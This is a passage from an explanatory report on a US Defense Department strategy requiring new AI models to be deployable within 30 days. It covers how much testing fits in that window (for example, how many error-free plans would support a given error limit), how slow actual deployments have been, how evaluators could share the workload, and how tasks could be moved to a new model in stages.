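Taken literally, the strategy requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but doesn't require any particular system to switch to it. The pressure to switch is still considerable, because the strategy rules out working with models that are "months or years old" and accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It does not specify what testing should happen within the 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month mandate to the June memorandum as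 well, but the White House text asks for frontier models "without delay" and gives no figure.

Actual deployments have been slower. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. The Pentagon announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would join its GenAI.mil platform, and Vincent reports that they arrived on 31 August 2026. Adding a supplier for the first time probably takes longer than updating a model already on the platform, so these examples do not prove that 30 days is impossible.

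#### What a case could support in 30 days

Suppose the operator wants to hold the planning assistant's new model to the same limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 plans. Showing that it meets this limit takes 2,995 plans without a serious error. If a program can score them, the test might take a day. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each plan, five experts each working six hours a day would need 25 working days, which is more than there are in a month. Security checks, analysis and approval might leave them only 12 days. They could then score 1,440 plans, which would support a limit of about 1 in 480 if none had a serious error.

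That could justify a narrow claim, for example that the new model is suitable for drafting plans that a planner and the fuel program both check. Thirty days would be too short to learn how planners' habits change with the new model or how it performs in other seasons.

The strategy also calls for system designs that permit "component replacement at commercial velocity", with interfaces that let another company fit a new part without the main contractor's help. If this applied to the runway finder, a rival's network might fit the interfaces perfectly but have none of the evidence behind version 12. At 50 landings a day, even the 1,400 landings for version 13 would take 28 days. The contract would also have to specify who updates the assurance case when the main contractor is not involved.

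Evaluators could gain time by starting earlier. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an order of 2 June that asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Results from testing an early version apply only if the supplier releases that same version.

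They could also share the work. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry say its evaluation capacity has not kept pace. If each supplier released a model every three months, evaluators would face 32 a year, with two or three 30-day evaluations always in progress. That excludes testing the models in particular systems. Six of the ten parts of the department that GAO surveyed said that sharing resources and best practices would help them apply the Responsible AI tenets, according to Military Times. A common set of tests for each new model would be an obvious place to start. The June memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days, by early October 2026, though officials were to review them before any publication.

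The operator can move tasks to the new model at different times. It could use the new model for routine drafting within 30 days and keep the old one for flight plans until the longer tests are finished. This works only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the old model running until then.
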